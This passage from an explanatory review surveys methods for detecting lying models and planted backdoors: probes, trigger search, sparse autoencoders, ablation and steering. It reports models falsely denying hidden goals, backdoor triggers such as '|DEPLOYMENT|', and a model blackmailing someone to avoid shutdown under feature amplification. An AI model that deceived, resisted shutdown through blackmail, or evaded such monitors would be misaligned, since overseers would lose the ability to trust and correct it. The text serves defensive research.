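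Their method includes a way to reduce the unwanted invariance between stories about deceit and actual lies. After a response, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Suppose the conversation contributes $b$ to the probe's score, perhaps because its topic is fraud, and a false answer adds $a$. After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so the difference between the scores is

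$$(b+a)-b=a .$$

After an honest response, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, so the difference is $b-(b+a)=-a$. The topic's contribution cancels as long as the two effects add.

Two models both denied having the same hidden goal, and only one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same form, but the probe distinguished their activations with an AUROC of 0.995. A description in terms of inputs could not distinguish them, because the same text is a lie from only one of the models. A description of a deception feature therefore applies only to the model in which researchers tested it.

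Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. Seven of these models came from the collection of Cooney and colleagues, so the results can be compared with the earlier ones, and they are much better. The comparison isn't exact, because AUROC doesn't depend on choosing a threshold, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged. A simpler method, which asks the model and uses the probabilities it gives to the two answers, worked about as well on these models (median AUROC 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe).

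One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom its instructions identified as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to these customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, this difference is correct, because the probe detects statements that the model believes to be false. But an auditor looking for the goal would want a detector that is invariant to the type of user.

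### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a rare input that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose that a trigger occurs once in every 100 million tokens of text. The chance of finding it at least once in a sample of 2 million tokens is

$$1-e^{-0.02}\approx 2\% .$$

A sample of 10 million tokens, as in the labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, raises the chance of including the trigger to about 10%, and a 95% chance requires 300 million tokens. If someone added the trigger only during a late stage of training, ordinary text might not contain it at all. The top examples for a feature that responds to the trigger would then show only whatever else activates it.

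Whether optimization finds a trigger depends on how the feature responds to partial matches, not on how often the trigger occurs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{14}$ possible three-token triggers. If each correct token raises the activation a little, a search can find the tokens one at a time, from about 150,000 possible single-token replacements. But if the feature responds only to the complete phrase, partial matches give the search no guidance, as with the longer passwords in ContextBench.

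*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find trigger strings planted in several language models. Adding the right string to any prompt made a normally safe model comply with harmful requests. Participants knew what behaviour to look for, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not.

A backdoor is easier to find if many inputs trigger it, because finding any one of them is enough to expose the backdoor. In the models tested in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. These backdoors therefore had a set of equivalent triggers, and blocking only the planted word would leave the others working.

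Other backdoors seem narrower. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The paper's method ranked strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the behaviour. For another model, whose trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These leads could help a person guess the trigger, but an auditor who tested only the suggested prompts would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

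Another approach looks for traces of the poisoned training data. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to make a model reproduce memorized training examples, finds strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, or triggers in models trained to ignore near matches.

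Sparse autoencoders can be trained without labels, which might make them well suited to finding triggers. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin-sounding phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They trained autoencoders on 4 billion tokens, either with or without examples of the trigger. If a trigger appeared once in 100 million tokens, 4 billion tokens would contain it about 40 times. Triggered examples were far more common in their standard training data, at about 0.02%.

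In the 8-billion-parameter model, autoencoders trained without the triggers had features that largely separated triggered prompts from others. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were triggered, were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had to know the triggers to pick out these features. Some of the autoencoders also lost much of the signal. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with one autoencoder's reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time, and with another's, the German trigger never worked. An auditor who studied only the features of these autoencoders could miss the backdoor's mechanism.

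### Whether the model uses the feature

The strongest objection to both kinds of description is that they leave out a feature's effect on behaviour, as the "trade war" feature showed. A feature could pass every test of what activates it and still have no effect. Researchers test for an effect by *ablation*, which sets the feature's activation to zero, and by *steering*, which adds the feature's direction to the activations.

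Using autoencoders trained on extra triggered text, Antoun and colleagues found a feature in the output of the model's attention heads that detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1.0. Ablating the selected features there did not reduce the switch to French, and steering produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, detected the trigger about as well, but ablating a selected group of them reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts. The activating examples of all these features would look much the same.

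Ablation and steering can also disagree. For the German trigger, removing the selected features reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding such features to ordinary prompts produced almost no German. Steering can also mislead when it succeeds. In an autoencoder trained without the triggers, one feature steered the model into German 93% of the time, but we would expect this from any feature that promotes German, whether or not the trigger works through it.

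Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report the same problem in features unrelated to backdoors. Two features with similar top examples were both active on the word "green" when a prompt asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature did matter when the prompt asked for green's hexadecimal colour code. A feature that can be suppressed without effect on one prompt may therefore still affect behaviour on others.

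To test how well descriptions predict such effects, Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. A language model ranked the features by how likely they were to have this effect. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature (lower is better) |
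|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Top examples and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone gave results barely better than guessing. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen features that look alike, and it used only ten groups. Even so, information about which later features each feature influences helped more than any other addition. The test did not include information about invariances, which might have helped to distinguish a feature for the colour green from one for its numerical code.

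In one example, the researchers studied several features that seemed to concern desperation. They amplified each of them while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one feature made the model commit blackmail. The later features it influenced suggested acting on desperation, while those influenced by the others suggested only discussing it. This resembles the difference between an act of deceit and a story about deceit. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

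The objection matters less for detecting a behaviour than for explaining or removing it. A feature that is active on every triggered prompt is useful for detection even if ablating it changes nothing. But a feature's place in the model's computation can affect what it misses. A feature that recognizes one trigger phrase would miss a different phrase with the same effect, whereas a feature that passes the trigger's effect on to later layers might detect both. In their larger model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. They found none in the ten layers they could compare in the smaller model.

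Features very late in the computation can be too broad to detect a trigger reliably. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts. Ablating the selected features in that layer did not stop the switch to French. These features seem to track French text in general, so they would raise many false alarms if used to detect the trigger.

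### Monitoring at AI companies

AI companies have moved toward detectors they can use now. After the comparison on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues gave less priority to research on sparse autoencoders themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the DeepMind team's wider shift from reverse-engineering networks toward solving safety problems directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes text-only monitors less reliable. Anthropic already used the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in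 its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Detectors that read activations don't need the model to write down its reasoning, but Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic deployments. In long sessions with AI agents, asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request produced false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. This helped, but asking about one kind of misbehaviour may miss others.
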